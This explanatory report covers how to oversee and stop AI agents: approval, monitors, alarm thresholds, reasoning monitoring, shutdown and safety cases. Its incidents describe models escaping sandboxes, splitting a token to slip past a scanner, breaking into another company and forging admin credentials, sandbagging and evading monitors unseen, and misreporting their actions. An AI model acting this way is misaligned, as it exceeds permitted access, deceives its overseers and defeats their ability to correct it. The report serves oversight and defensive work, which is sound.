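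Confinement would matter less if developers could tell in advance which models will try to get out. Anthropic has added a deliberately misconfigured hacking task, with no permitted solution, to its pre-release tests, but says it is still challenging to detect the most worrying behaviour reliably.

OpenAI plans to keep frontier training offline until better safeguards justify wider access. Engadget noted that OpenAI has not said what those safeguards would be, so outsiders have no standard for judging a decision to reconnect.

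## Can people watch an agent and stop it in time?

People can't check every action of a busy agent, and those who try soon approve nearly everything. Automated checks catch more in the tests published so far, but they also raise false alarms and miss some dangerous actions. Somebody has to act on each alarm, and to stop the agent properly, they have to stop every copy of it and deal with whatever it left behind.

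### Before, during or after the action

A person can approve an action before the agent takes it, watch the agent work and interrupt it, or review the record afterwards. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend building all three into an agent's workflow. Approval can prevent harm completely, but the agent has to wait for it. Live monitoring lets the agent keep working, but some damage may happen before anyone reacts. Reviewing afterwards takes the least work, because the reviewer can check a sample, but it helps only if someone can still repair the damage.

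The right choice depends on whether anyone can undo the action and how much harm it could do.

| | Easy to undo | Hard or impossible to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Little damage | Editing a file that has saved earlier versions: review afterwards | Sending a routine reply to a customer: live monitoring, plus a sample reviewed afterwards |
| Serious damage | Changing a server's settings when a tested backup exists: live monitoring | Deleting a production database, paying a large sum or sending out confidential files: approval beforehand |

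Anthropic sorts actions in a similar way in Claude Code, its coding agent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the agent can read and search files without a check. It can also edit files in the project folder without one, because programmers can review those edits and restore earlier versions. Shell commands, web requests and new sub-agents go through an automated check first.

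People can easily overestimate how reversible an action is. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that the company had told to post some results only to Slack. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox and posted them to a public GitHub project instead. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other participants had already read it, and six later record-setting entries cited it.

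The Five Eyes agencies suggest requiring several agents to agree on an action when the stakes are moderate. When the stakes are high, they want a person's approval as well. Agents that run on the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent reviewers.

### What it would take to check everything

Hugging Face traced roughly 17,600 actions to the July intruders. They took place over five days, at an average of about 2.4 a minute. Checking each one for 30 seconds would take about 147 hours, so one reviewer working all 120 hours of those five days would fall behind. Four people a day, each working an eight-hour shift, could just about keep up.

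Four reviewers, which most large companies could afford, would have been enough only if they had known which actions to check. The investigators knew where to look because they counted these actions afterwards. During the attack OpenAI had tens of thousands of agents running, and reviewers would have had to check all of them to be sure of seeing these actions. A reviewer can also read a command in thirty seconds, but often can't work out in that time what it contributes to a longer plan.

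### How closely people look

Claude Code users approve 97% of the permission requests they see, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one request per session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands overall, about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

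Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. It missed 116, and the testers caught only 6 of those, so adding a human approval step would have helped very little. However, Anthropic ran the comparison to support a change to its own product, and the testers were working in a study environment, where people may check less carefully than they would if their own systems were at risk.

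Many users avoid permission requests. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and nearly half of active command-line users have written a rule that approves some shell commands in advance. Most of those rules are broad enough to allow practically any command.

People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Some rejections are probably about taste or efficiency rather than safety, but they show that people read the plans. A deployer could therefore ask people to approve the plan and a few irreversible steps, and let software check the rest.

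Experienced users already work somewhat like this. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes a February 2026 Anthropic study of millions of interactions. As users gained experience, they approved fewer individual steps but interrupted the agent more often. According to a summary on the wiki jc-aiwiki, use of automatic approval rose from 20% among new users to over 40% among the most experienced, and the interruption rate rose from 5% to about 9%.

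According to the same summary, the longest stretches of uninterrupted work grew from under 25 to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, while the typical stretch stayed at about 45 seconds. Most stretches were therefore still short enough for a person to follow, and only a small number of long ones were difficult to monitor live. The study doesn't establish that the extra interruptions prevented harm, since a user may interrupt just to change direction.

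### What automated monitors check

A monitor needs a record of what the user asked for, every tool call and its result, and the messages between agents. ASD's ACSC and its partners also want the record to include changes to identities and privileges, and want tool use logged in a form people can read. They warn that tools may do some of their work outside the monitored system, where the log may not record it.

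The simplest monitors use fixed rules. A rule might raise an alarm when one computer tries many network ports in quick succession, because intruders do this to find a way in. This kind of activity triggered OpenAI's alert of 27 June. Rules are predictable and inexpensive to run, but they only catch patterns someone has described beforehand.

A second AI model can check actions that no rule covers. In Anthropic's auto mode, this model receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed tool calls, and compares each call with a list of blocked categories and with what the user authorised. In one case, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of work on a software project), and the agent tried to delete branches on the shared server. The check should block this, because the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

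Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations before the second model decides, because the agent could use them to argue that the user had implicitly agreed. The company also removes tool results, which could contain instructions planted by an attacker. Without those results, however, the second model lacks the information to distinguish a file name the agent found in a search from one it invented.

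Sub-agents need extra checks because their instructions come from another agent but look to a monitor like a user's request. Anthropic therefore checks the task when the first agent hands it over, while the original request is still available for comparison. When the work comes back, it checks the sub-agent's full history in case something the sub-agent read hijacked it.

### Where to set the alarm

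This kind of monitor in effect gives each action a score, and the operator chooses the score that triggers an alarm. A lower threshold catches more of the dangerous actions but also flags more harmless ones.

Anthropic's two-stage check illustrates the trade-off between missing dangerous actions and flagging harmless ones. A fast first stage, tuned to be cautious, missed 6.6% of dangerous actions and flagged 8.5% of harmless ones. A slower second stage re-examines the flagged actions. With both stages, false alarms fell to 0.4%, but misses rose to 17%. The miss rates come from only 52 real cases, so the true miss rate for the full system could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

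Even a low false-alarm rate causes trouble when dangerous actions are rare. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, of which 100 are dangerous and 999,900 are harmless.

| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions caught | 93 | 83 |
| Dangerous actions missed | 7 | 17 |
| False alarms | About 85,000 | About 4,000 |
| Alarms that are real | 1 in 910 | 1 in 49 |
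| Time to check every alarm at 30 seconds each | 709 hours | 34 hours |

The share of alarms that are real is

b(1 − m) ÷ [b(1 − m) + (1 − b)f]

where b is the share of actions that are dangerous (the base rate), m is the miss rate and f is the false-alarm rate. With both stages, this comes to about 2%. If 1 action in 100 were dangerous, the same monitor would be right in about two-thirds of its alarms. A developer's claim that its monitor has few false alarms therefore means little unless it also estimates how common the dangerous actions are.

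A reviewer who finds 48 false alarms for every real one will probably start dismissing them, just as Claude Code users approve requests out of habit. Anthropic avoids most of this by having the software block the action and prompt the agent to look for a safer way, instead of sending each alarm to a person. After a false alarm, the agent usually has to retry only once. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system stops the agent and asks the user. If no user is present, it ends the process.

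These limits will sometimes stop very long tasks unnecessarily. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a harmless agent would reach 20 blocks after about 5,000 checked actions on average. The limits also let a determined agent keep trying variations of a dangerous action until the third block. As with repeated prompt injections, each try raises the chance that at least one succeeds. If each try had an independent 17% chance of getting through, at least one of three would succeed 43% of the time (1 − 0.83³), though similar tries are unlikely to be independent.

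Among sessions from ordinary use that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

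### Watching the whole sequence

Monitors, like permissions, can miss harm that builds up over several steps. OpenAI found this during internal use of a model built to work on its own for long periods. A scanner had blocked the model from using an authentication token. In response, the model split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when the program ran, so the complete token never passed through the scanner.

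OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that checks the agent's entire sequence of actions for signs that it is evading a restriction. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. OpenAI then replayed a small set of earlier cases and reported that the new safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour and that everything they missed was low in severity.

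Some of those misses look more serious than the label suggests. In one, the model tried without a good reason to log in to other employees' machines. In another, it ran a command to kill every process it had permission to kill, and did no damage only because the command timed out. OpenAI seems to have given weight to the outcome, but an agent that makes the same attempt elsewhere may succeed.

The first version interrupted users too often, and OpenAI has since been tuning it to interrupt them less. OpenAI has not published miss or false-alarm rates, so outsiders can't tell whether the tuning has made it miss more.

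OpenAI published this account on 20 July, the same day it linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's monitoring had focused on employees' use of coding agents and left out much of its research, including the tests that went wrong. Operators need good monitors, but they also need to connect them to the agents most likely to cause trouble.

### Reading the agent's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. A monitor that reads it may detect a plan before the agent carries it out. The July agents, for example, often described their attempts at deception openly.

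In August OpenAI set a goal of monitoring its models' reasoning wherever they have tools. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If staff can't confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they should pause the work. OpenAI was also developing a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers.

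An hour is fast enough for some attacks but not others. On 11 July, an agent first obtained internal data from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 UTC, and Hugging Face's credentials were on the agents' message board by 05:04. Staff who took the full hour would have been too late to prevent that theft, but they would still have had more than ten hours before the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers.

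By September, this monitoring covered all internal use of GPT-6 Astra with tools, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Astra was then OpenAI's most capable released model. The company paused any internal work that didn't meet the new rules and added similar monitoring of customers' use of Astra with tools.

But the reasoning itself had become less useful for monitoring. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to avoid detection, it could deliberately underperform without the monitors noticing, and it sometimes evaded them during sabotage tasks. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card as describing a "substantial decrease" in monitorability.

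The model's design may be part of the reason. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra does some of its reasoning in a form that isn't natural language, so people can't read it. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and several colleagues objected that the original report in The Information had caused undue alarm. They said OpenAI had limited its use of the technique.

OpenAI points out that its evidence of evasion comes largely from tests that told the model to evade. It also reports that Astra respects security limits better than its predecessor, with about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. If those flags depend partly on written reasoning, some of the drop could be because Astra's reasoning reveals less rather than because it behaves better. A test that scored only the model's actions would help distinguish between these explanations.

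Deployers should therefore make sure they can catch harmful actions without relying on readable reasoning. Anthropic's action check ignores reasoning, so hiding its intentions doesn't help a model evade it. The check would miss an agent whose individual actions look innocent but whose reasoning reveals a harmful aim, so a reasoning monitor is still worth running.

### What it takes to stop an agent

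An agent can be harder to stop than a chatbot, because programs and sub-agents it has started may keep running after it is shut down, and passwords it has copied may still work. The deployer first has to revoke the agent's credentials, including any it has found or created. In July, agents running on a different OpenAI model recovered a signing key that earlier agents had left in shared storage, and used it to issue themselves new administrator credentials. In such a case, responders have to replace the key as well as revoke the old credentials.

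They also have to halt every related agent, which requires an accurate list of what is running. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the family of models behind the break-in. It later found another copy from the same family and shut that down on 29 July. The company has since been developing a tool to halt tests by type of agent or task, so that staff don't have to find them one by one.

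Logs and files must survive an agent's shutdown. ASD's ACSC and its partners advise running agents where they can't write to the logs, because an agent that can edit its own logs could mislead investigators. OpenAI established its link to the Hugging Face break-in through files its responders had preserved from an outside account.

The next step is to reverse the agents' changes. On 20 July OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 software repositories that the agents had used for messages. The responders then began rebuilding the compromised systems from scratch, which is safer than undoing each known change because it also removes changes that nobody has found. The Five Eyes agencies advise keeping earlier versions so that staff can return to a known good state, but doing so cannot recover data that has already left the system.

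Stopping an agent can cause damage too, for example if it is halfway through moving a database. The agencies recommend designing systems to keep partly working when something fails, and restricting an agent's permissions automatically when it behaves unexpectedly. If the alarm is false, cutting an agent back to read-only access does less harm than a full shutdown, so a deployer can reasonably do it on weaker evidence.

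Finally, a named person needs the authority to stop the agent, and someone has to be available to use that authority at night and on weekends. Detection achieves little if staff then let the run continue, as they did after OpenAI's 27 June alert. Under the company's newer rule, the run is paused when it is unclear whether an alarm is real, and anyone who wants to continue has to show that the alarm is false. This is a better default for dangerous tests. For a hospital or power company, a pause could itself be dangerous, so its plan should specify which agents staff may stop immediately and what will take over those agents' work.

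### Must a person always be involved?

US officials disagreed about this at a conference in Washington on 21 October. Ajay Phogat, a senior adviser at Customs and Border Protection, said that a human always has to be in the loop and that his agency was taking this approach (MeriTalk, 2026). He also wanted approved models, clear policies and protection for personal and law enforcement data.

Rudolf Rojas, who leads IT security work at the Agriculture Department, doubted that agencies could keep a person involved at every step, given staff cuts and limited contract support. He preferred to let agents work and report back, with narrow privileges and continuous monitoring, but said he would not want to give one his own access rights.

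For routine work, the evidence favors Rojas. A person who approves hundreds of requests a day catches few of the dangerous ones, so requiring approval may mainly create a false impression of control. But his alternative also needs staff. In the example above, checking every alarm from the better monitor would take 34 hours of work a day, and an agency without the money to hire reviewers may also struggle to hire people to respond to alarms.

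Phogat's position is stronger for actions that are serious and hard to undo, such as releasing law enforcement records. These should be rare enough for a person to review each one carefully. His rule would be more useful if it specified which decisions the person makes and how much time they get, because "in the loop" could describe either a careful reviewer or someone who just clicks "approve".

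The same disagreement arises over automatic shutdown. At an event on 2 December, Nitin Pillai of the security company Appgate argued that staff who investigate alerts by hand may be too slow to prevent data theft, MeriTalk reported. He has a commercial interest in this argument, because Appgate is developing software that quarantines an agent when it departs from its normal behaviour, but the July timings support his point about speed. For mission-critical systems, however, organisations could let a person decide whether to shut down, because a false alarm might stop something people depend on.

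## What should a developer's plan for deploying agents contain?

A deployment plan sets out what a developer's agents may do, which controls will limit them, what evidence shows they work, and when the developer will stop the agents. It should be specific enough for an outsider to tell whether the developer has kept to it. OpenAI and Anthropic have published a lot about their safeguards since July 2026. Their promises are least precise about when they would stop an agent and about agents that work only inside their own companies.

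### The parts of a plan

Developers don't yet have an agreed template for a deployment plan. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports what more than 20 leaders and experts said AI security most needs. Permission frameworks for agents ranked third in importance and a risk management framework for agents tenth, so the experts regard both as work still to do. Three of the paper's twelve authors work for Irregular, which ran Anthropic's July tests and sells security assessments, but RAND had independent reviewers check the paper for bias.

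Suppose a developer wants its engineers to use Mender, a fictional coding agent that runs code, installs packages and proposes changes to the company's software. The table lists each part of a usable plan, with a short entry for Mender.

| Part | What the developer should settle | Entry for Mender |
|---|---|---|
| Uses and users | Who may use the agent, for what, and what is off limits | 20 engineers at first, later 200; bug fixes and tests in 40 listed code repositories; no login, payment or security code |
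| Reach | Everything the agent can read, change or contact, directly or through another service | Reads the 40 repositories; proposes changes but can't merge them; contacts only the model and a package mirror with no outside connection |
| Expected failures and attackers | How the agent could cause harm, and who might make it do so | Instructions planted in packages or bug reports; weakening a test so that bad code passes; using credentials it finds; misuse by an engineer |
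| Controls | At least one for each expected failure | A new virtual machine for each task, no stored credentials, an automated monitor, an engineer's approval of every change |
| Evidence | Who tested each control, how, and what got through | Red-team results, a review drill with planted flaws, timed shutdown drills |
| Stages | What the agent may do at each stage, and what evidence opens the next | Three months with 20 engineers, then a new review |
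| Conditions for stopping | Observable events that pause or withdraw the agent | Contact with an unlisted address; use of a credential nobody issued to it; ten minutes without a working monitor |
| Responsible people | Who can stop the agent and who can restart it | The engineer on call can stop it alone; only the head of security can restart it |
| Incident reporting | Who hears about an incident, and how soon | Affected outsiders within 24 hours; a monthly search of old records for missed cases |

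The list of what the agent can reach is probably the easiest part of the plan for an outsider to check. FedScoop's *Federal AI needs an authority ladder before agents get the keys*, an opinion piece by the consultant Gleb Tsipursky, proposes an "authority statement" for every agent a US federal agency buys. The statement would list the agent's credentials, network reach, rights to run code, access to data, ways to contact outsiders, and the actions it can take without a person's approval.

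Such a list also has to cover what the agent can reach indirectly. Before the July break-in, OpenAI could have truthfully written that its sandboxes had no direct internet access. For each service the agent can contact, the developer should also list what that service can contact and who else can write to it.

The list of expected failures should draw on what agents have already done. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, from December 2026, describes AI auditors that change tasks and environments until a model misbehaves. They found models that used other people's credentials, removed validation checks that were in the way, tried to cross sandbox boundaries to recover lost data, and made up replacement records without telling the user. In ordinary internal work, an agent switched off security alerts because a user had told it not to send Slack messages, a failure that Mender's developer would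 not have thought of by listing attackers.

A stopping rule needs a fast way to stop agents and a person willing to use it. In November, OpenAI reported that it had built a system called Control Room, which stops research workloads from producing further model output within 35 seconds of a command. The system is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so research teams don't each have to build their own. However, someone still has to give the command, and in June the on-call staff never did.

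A single person can stop Mender, but only someone more senior can restart it. The people who approve a launch are usually also responsible for its revenue, so they shouldn't be the only ones who can halt it.

### How much freedom to give an agent, and how soon

In a staged release, the developer first gives a few users an agent with narrow permissions, and expands its use only when the evidence so far supports it. Official and private advisers agree on this approach but disagree about how far use should eventually expand.

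ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend the strictest limits on agent use. They advise organisations to start small, use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never give them broad or unrestricted access. They also suggest that organisations consider whether they could simplify or drop a repetitive task instead of giving it to an agent.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority is more permissive in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (January 2026). It calls for human approval at important checkpoints, such as before an irreversible action, rather than confining all agents to low-risk work. It also asks organisations to assess each use, set limits in advance on the agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data, keep people accountable, and introduce agents gradually.

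Tsipursky's "authority ladder" allows the most autonomy, in exchange for more evidence. It has three levels:

- Advisory systems read approved information and propose answers, and a person decides whether to act.
- Bounded agents take reversible actions in a tightly limited environment, with short-lived credentials and full logs.
- Consequential agents can run code in production, reach sensitive networks, contact outsiders without review, or make decisions with legal or financial effects. An agency would first need an independent evaluation, strong isolation, continuous monitoring, quick revocation of credentials and a tested response to incidents.

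The three approaches would treat Mender differently. A company's source code is often sensitive, so a strict reading of the Five Eyes advice would keep Mender out of most of the 40 repositories. Singapore's framework would probably allow Mender to work in them, as long as engineers approve its changes. Mender is a bounded agent on the ladder, and would become a consequential one if it could merge its own changes into production.

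The Five Eyes ceiling is a sensible default for a company new to agents. It is less useful to organisations already above it, such as those that use agents in defence. The ladder lists conditions for those organisations, but it sets no minimum standard for evaluation results.

The ladder also sorts agents by the authority their owner intends to give them. By that measure, OpenAI's July agents were bounded, since they worked on test problems in sandboxes, yet they ended up with administrator rights at another company. A developer should therefore choose the level based on what the agent could reach if one control failed. On that basis, Mender is already a consequential agent, because its flawed code will run in production if a reviewer misses the flaw.

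A small first stage limits the damage but is unlikely to reveal rare failures. If 20 engineers each give Mender five tasks a day for 60 working days, it will do 6,000 tasks. If it does something seriously harmful once in 100,000 tasks, the chance of seeing this during the first stage is only about 6% (1 − 0.99999⁶⁰⁰⁰). The developer learns more by counting near misses, such as blocked attempts to use a stray credential. If those are a hundred times as common, the first stage should produce about six.

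Early stages can also show what the tests left out. OpenAI found that its long-running model failed during limited internal use in ways that its pre-deployment tests had not covered. It turned those failures into new tests and reported that models that improved on them also behaved more safely in real use. It concluded that a test should match the length of the work the agent will do. A plan should therefore treat a move from ten-minute tasks to ten-hour tasks as a new stage, even if the model and its permissions stay the same.

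### Claim, argument and evidence

The evidence for a plan is hard to judge if it is only a collection of test results. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) counts applying a system to real-world tasks as deployment, so a developer's use of its own agents for such tasks would also need a safety case.

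A safety case consists of a claim, evidence, and an argument that connects them. The claim might be that Mender can't reach the internet, and the evidence might be a thousand failed connection attempts. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, for example because the attempts covered every route out of the sandbox and used methods at least as good as Mender's own. Weak cases often leave the argument out, and readers then assume that a large number of tests is enough to support the claim.

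OpenAI argues in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that nobody designed.

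The proposal covers technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of incidents. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, its recommendations include:

- checking training tasks so that models don't earn rewards for cheating
- tracking how often a model recognises that it is in a test, with a level that blocks further progress
- hiding the model's written reasoning from automated graders, so that training doesn't teach it to hide its intentions
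- attacking the sandbox with versions of the model still in training
- storing agents' records where nobody can alter them
- pausing a run automatically when a serious alert comes in.

These practices are useful, but to make a safety case the developer also has to argue how they together reduce risk, and say which risks remain. Unalterable records, for example, help investigators after an incident but do little to show that the next run will be safe. OpenAI also limited the guidelines to reinforcement learning, so they don't cover its employees' or customers' use of agents.

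A later project comes closer to a full argument. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside groups whose work is meant to complement its safety cases. thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that one of them, Apollo Research, will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers. It will assess four claims: that training didn't reward this, that strong tests don't bring it out, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

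Writing the claims out shows how they depend on each other. OpenAI can know that no model has attempted subversion only if its monitors would have noticed an attempt. The claim about internal use is therefore no stronger than the claim about detection, which is already weaker because GPT-6 Astra's reasoning reveals less.

Test scores are better evidence of which of two models is safer than of how often either will misbehave. OpenAI found that models which often think about being tested respected warnings more in real use than in comparable tests. This surprised the company, since a model might be expected to behave best when it knows it is being watched. Models that scored better in the tests still tended to behave better in real use.

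Observing real work avoids some of these problems, but monitors don't catch everything, and when a safeguard blocks an action, the developer can't see what the agent would have done next. AI auditors can find rare failures, but they can't show how common those failures are because they search for the worst cases. A developer that uses all three methods should explain which claim each one supports.

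### A safety case for Mender

The main claim is that Mender has less than a 5% chance of causing serious harm during its three-month first stage. Serious harm here means a production outage, a leak of company code or an intrusion into another system. The main claim depends on four supporting claims, all of which must be true. All the figures are invented.

| Supporting claim | Argument | Evidence | Main doubt |
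|---|---|---|---|
| Mender can't reach outside systems | Network limits outside its virtual machine permit only two addresses, and neither forwards traffic | A connection test every morning; AI attackers found 9 of 10 gaps that testers had planted | A kind of gap nobody thought to plant |
| A hostile package can't do lasting damage | Staff approve packages before they enter the mirror, and each virtual machine disappears after its task | The mirror rejected all 50 known malicious packages in a test | A new malicious package that looks harmless |
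| Harmful code won't reach production (weakest step) | An engineer reads and approves every change | Reviewers caught 14 of 20 flaws that testers had planted | Reviewers who are busy or trust Mender too much |
| Staff can stop Mender before an attempt succeeds | The monitor alerts an engineer who can stop every copy | Five drills, with a typical time of six minutes | An attempt that takes less than six minutes |

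Human review is the weakest step because the other controls stop working once an engineer merges a change. The new code then runs in production, outside the virtual machine and with whatever rights the company's software has. An attacker who plants instructions in a bug report can therefore succeed without Mender escaping the virtual machine, if it writes a subtle flaw and an engineer accepts it.

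Suppose one in 100,000 proposed changes contains a serious hidden flaw, and reviewers miss 30% of these flaws, as they did in the drill. With one change per task, the first stage will produce 6,000 changes. The expected number of serious flaws reaching production is 6,000 × 0.00001 × 0.3 = 0.018, which gives about a 2% chance of at least one. The developer can defend its 5% claim if the other steps add little risk.

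When 200 engineers use Mender for another three months, it will produce 60,000 changes. The chance of at least one serious flaw in production rises to about 16%, although neither Mender nor its controls have changed. The safety case for the first stage therefore can't justify the next stage.

A second reviewer would help. If the two reviewers' mistakes were independent, 9% of flaws would get past both, and the risk would fall to about 5%. But two engineers who read the same plausible explanation from Mender will often make the same mistake. The company could also expand to 100 engineers instead of 200, or limit Mender to software that staff can restore within minutes.

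The calculation depends on two uncertain numbers. The drill used only 20 planted flaws, so the true share that reviewers catch could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 88%. The rate of one in 100,000 is closer to a guess, because the first stage is far too short to measure it. Even so, the developer has stated what it is assuming, and an assessor can challenge it.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic promise

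The largest developers already have company-wide safety policies, but these mostly concern models rather than particular agents. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* relies on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability defined in advance. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model that reaches the High level until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. At the Critical level, it also requires such safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. A group of OpenAI's leaders recommends safeguards, senior management accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

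The thresholds cover biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) listed long-range autonomy, deliberate underperformance in tests and undermining safeguards only as "research categories". OpenAI was still developing tests for them and had not judged that they met its criteria for tracking, which include being measurable. These categories are close to what went wrong in July 2026.

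A capability threshold also doesn't account for the danger that comes from an agent's access. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database needed only permission to run the command, not exceptional abilities.

Internal deployment matters because research agents may work inside a developer for months before release, often with access to its code and computing systems. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) covers released models and, "in some cases", internal models that might get around human oversight. That wording leaves OpenAI a lot of room to decide which internal models to include.

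OpenAI's later statements are firmer. In September it announced that it now requires an alignment evaluation before employees can use Astra and similar models. In November it described three stages (research, internal deployment and external deployment), with a safety review before a model moves from one to the next. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on sandboxes and monitoring. Once employees use the model, it can reach the wider internet, Slack and internal infrastructure, so OpenAI depends more on the model's alignment.

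This makes internal release one of the riskiest steps, and outsiders usually learn about it late. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a chapter on internal deployment, but the company published it on the day of the public release. The November overview also says only that decisions "may be reviewed" with the safety advisory group, which is weaker than requiring a review every time.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to contain stronger commitments to halt work. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that early policies, including Anthropic's, set conditions for halting development and deployment when safeguards were insufficient. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), the 2025 version also required Anthropic to make an "affirmative case" that identified the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explained how it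 had reduced them to an acceptable level. This is close to a safety case, and it addresses the main worry about research agents inside a company.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 24 February 2026 and removed the pledge to pause development without adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026). The policy now relies on Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set goals for safety work, and Risk Reports, which assess the danger from the company's models. Outsiders could learn more from a good risk report than from a threshold, but publishing one doesn't oblige Anthropic to pause development.

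OpenAI's promise also depends on what its competitors do. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical abilities without comparable safeguards, the April 2025 framework lets OpenAI relax its requirements. OpenAI would have to acknowledge the change publicly, judge that it didn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Neither policy can replace a plan for each agent, because an outsider can't learn from a company-wide policy which systems a particular research agent can reach this month or who would stop it.

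### What the companies did in 2026

OpenAI's conduct in August partly matched its framework. On 7 August it decided that Astra might have Critical hacking ability, and it then applied its strictest research controls to the model while it was still in development, as the framework requires. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported that the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer and continued smaller runs to test its safeguards.

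These steps were expensive. The new monitoring alone added an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered. The framework had done nothing to prevent the July break-in, because OpenAI had not classed any model as Critical before Astra. The company strengthened its research controls both because of the break-in and because it expected to cross the Critical threshold.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its warning about the model's hacking ability. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reported that access would initially be limited to businesses, so that they could fix weaknesses in their systems. This gave defenders a head start against people who might misuse the model. The Five Eyes agencies recommend expanding what an agent can do in stages, but this rollout restricted only who could use Astra, so a business in the first group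 could still have given its agent far too much access.

OpenAI responded better to an incident in September, when it paused training for 11 days, than in June, when staff let training continue. A plan should still set the conditions for pausing and resuming in advance, because a company that decides during a crisis what counts as fixed may settle for whatever it can finish quickly.

The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence that a developer will hold back a model because of test results. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reported that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes described its own actions inaccurately, and went beyond the tasks it had permission to do without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points.

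Jain's published remarks include no pass mark, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI had set one before it saw the results. thezvi notes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the decision as part of the normal course of business, because the model wouldn't have been good for users. A model that misleads its users is a poor product as well as a safety problem, so the case doesn't show what OpenAI would do with a model that was popular with customers but that its safety team didn't trust.

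A developer might still use a model internally after cancelling its release. OpenAI said it hoped to use the same base model for further training. A plan should state whether employees may use a model that failed its release tests, and with which permissions, because the same deceptive behaviour could do more damage on the developer's own systems.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after it announced that it had shelved 6.1. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) noted that the release came days before Anthropic's stock market debut, while OpenAI was raising money at a $1.25 trillion valuation. OpenAI's tests for GPT-6.2 cover misleading users and exceeding permissions, the faults that stopped 6.1. The most useful evidence would be both models' scores on the same tests, including some that OpenAI wrote after it finished training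 6.2. Without those newer tests, an improvement could mean that the model learned to do well on familiar ones.

Anthropic's record doesn't follow its policy closely either. After dropping its pledge to pause, it stopped external hacking tests and some high-risk training in the summer, and later delayed the first phase of training for new frontier models by six weeks. Anthropic said the delay had nothing to do with any security incident, according to coverage of the proposals that it and OpenAI made around the start of December. A company may pause without having promised to, but outsiders can't count on it doing so again.

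OpenAI has proposed that developers prove their safeguards are adequate each time a model is about to pass an agreed limit on capability. The limit would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The first criteria would concern how well people can monitor the model. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published figures also come from internal code that outsiders can't check.

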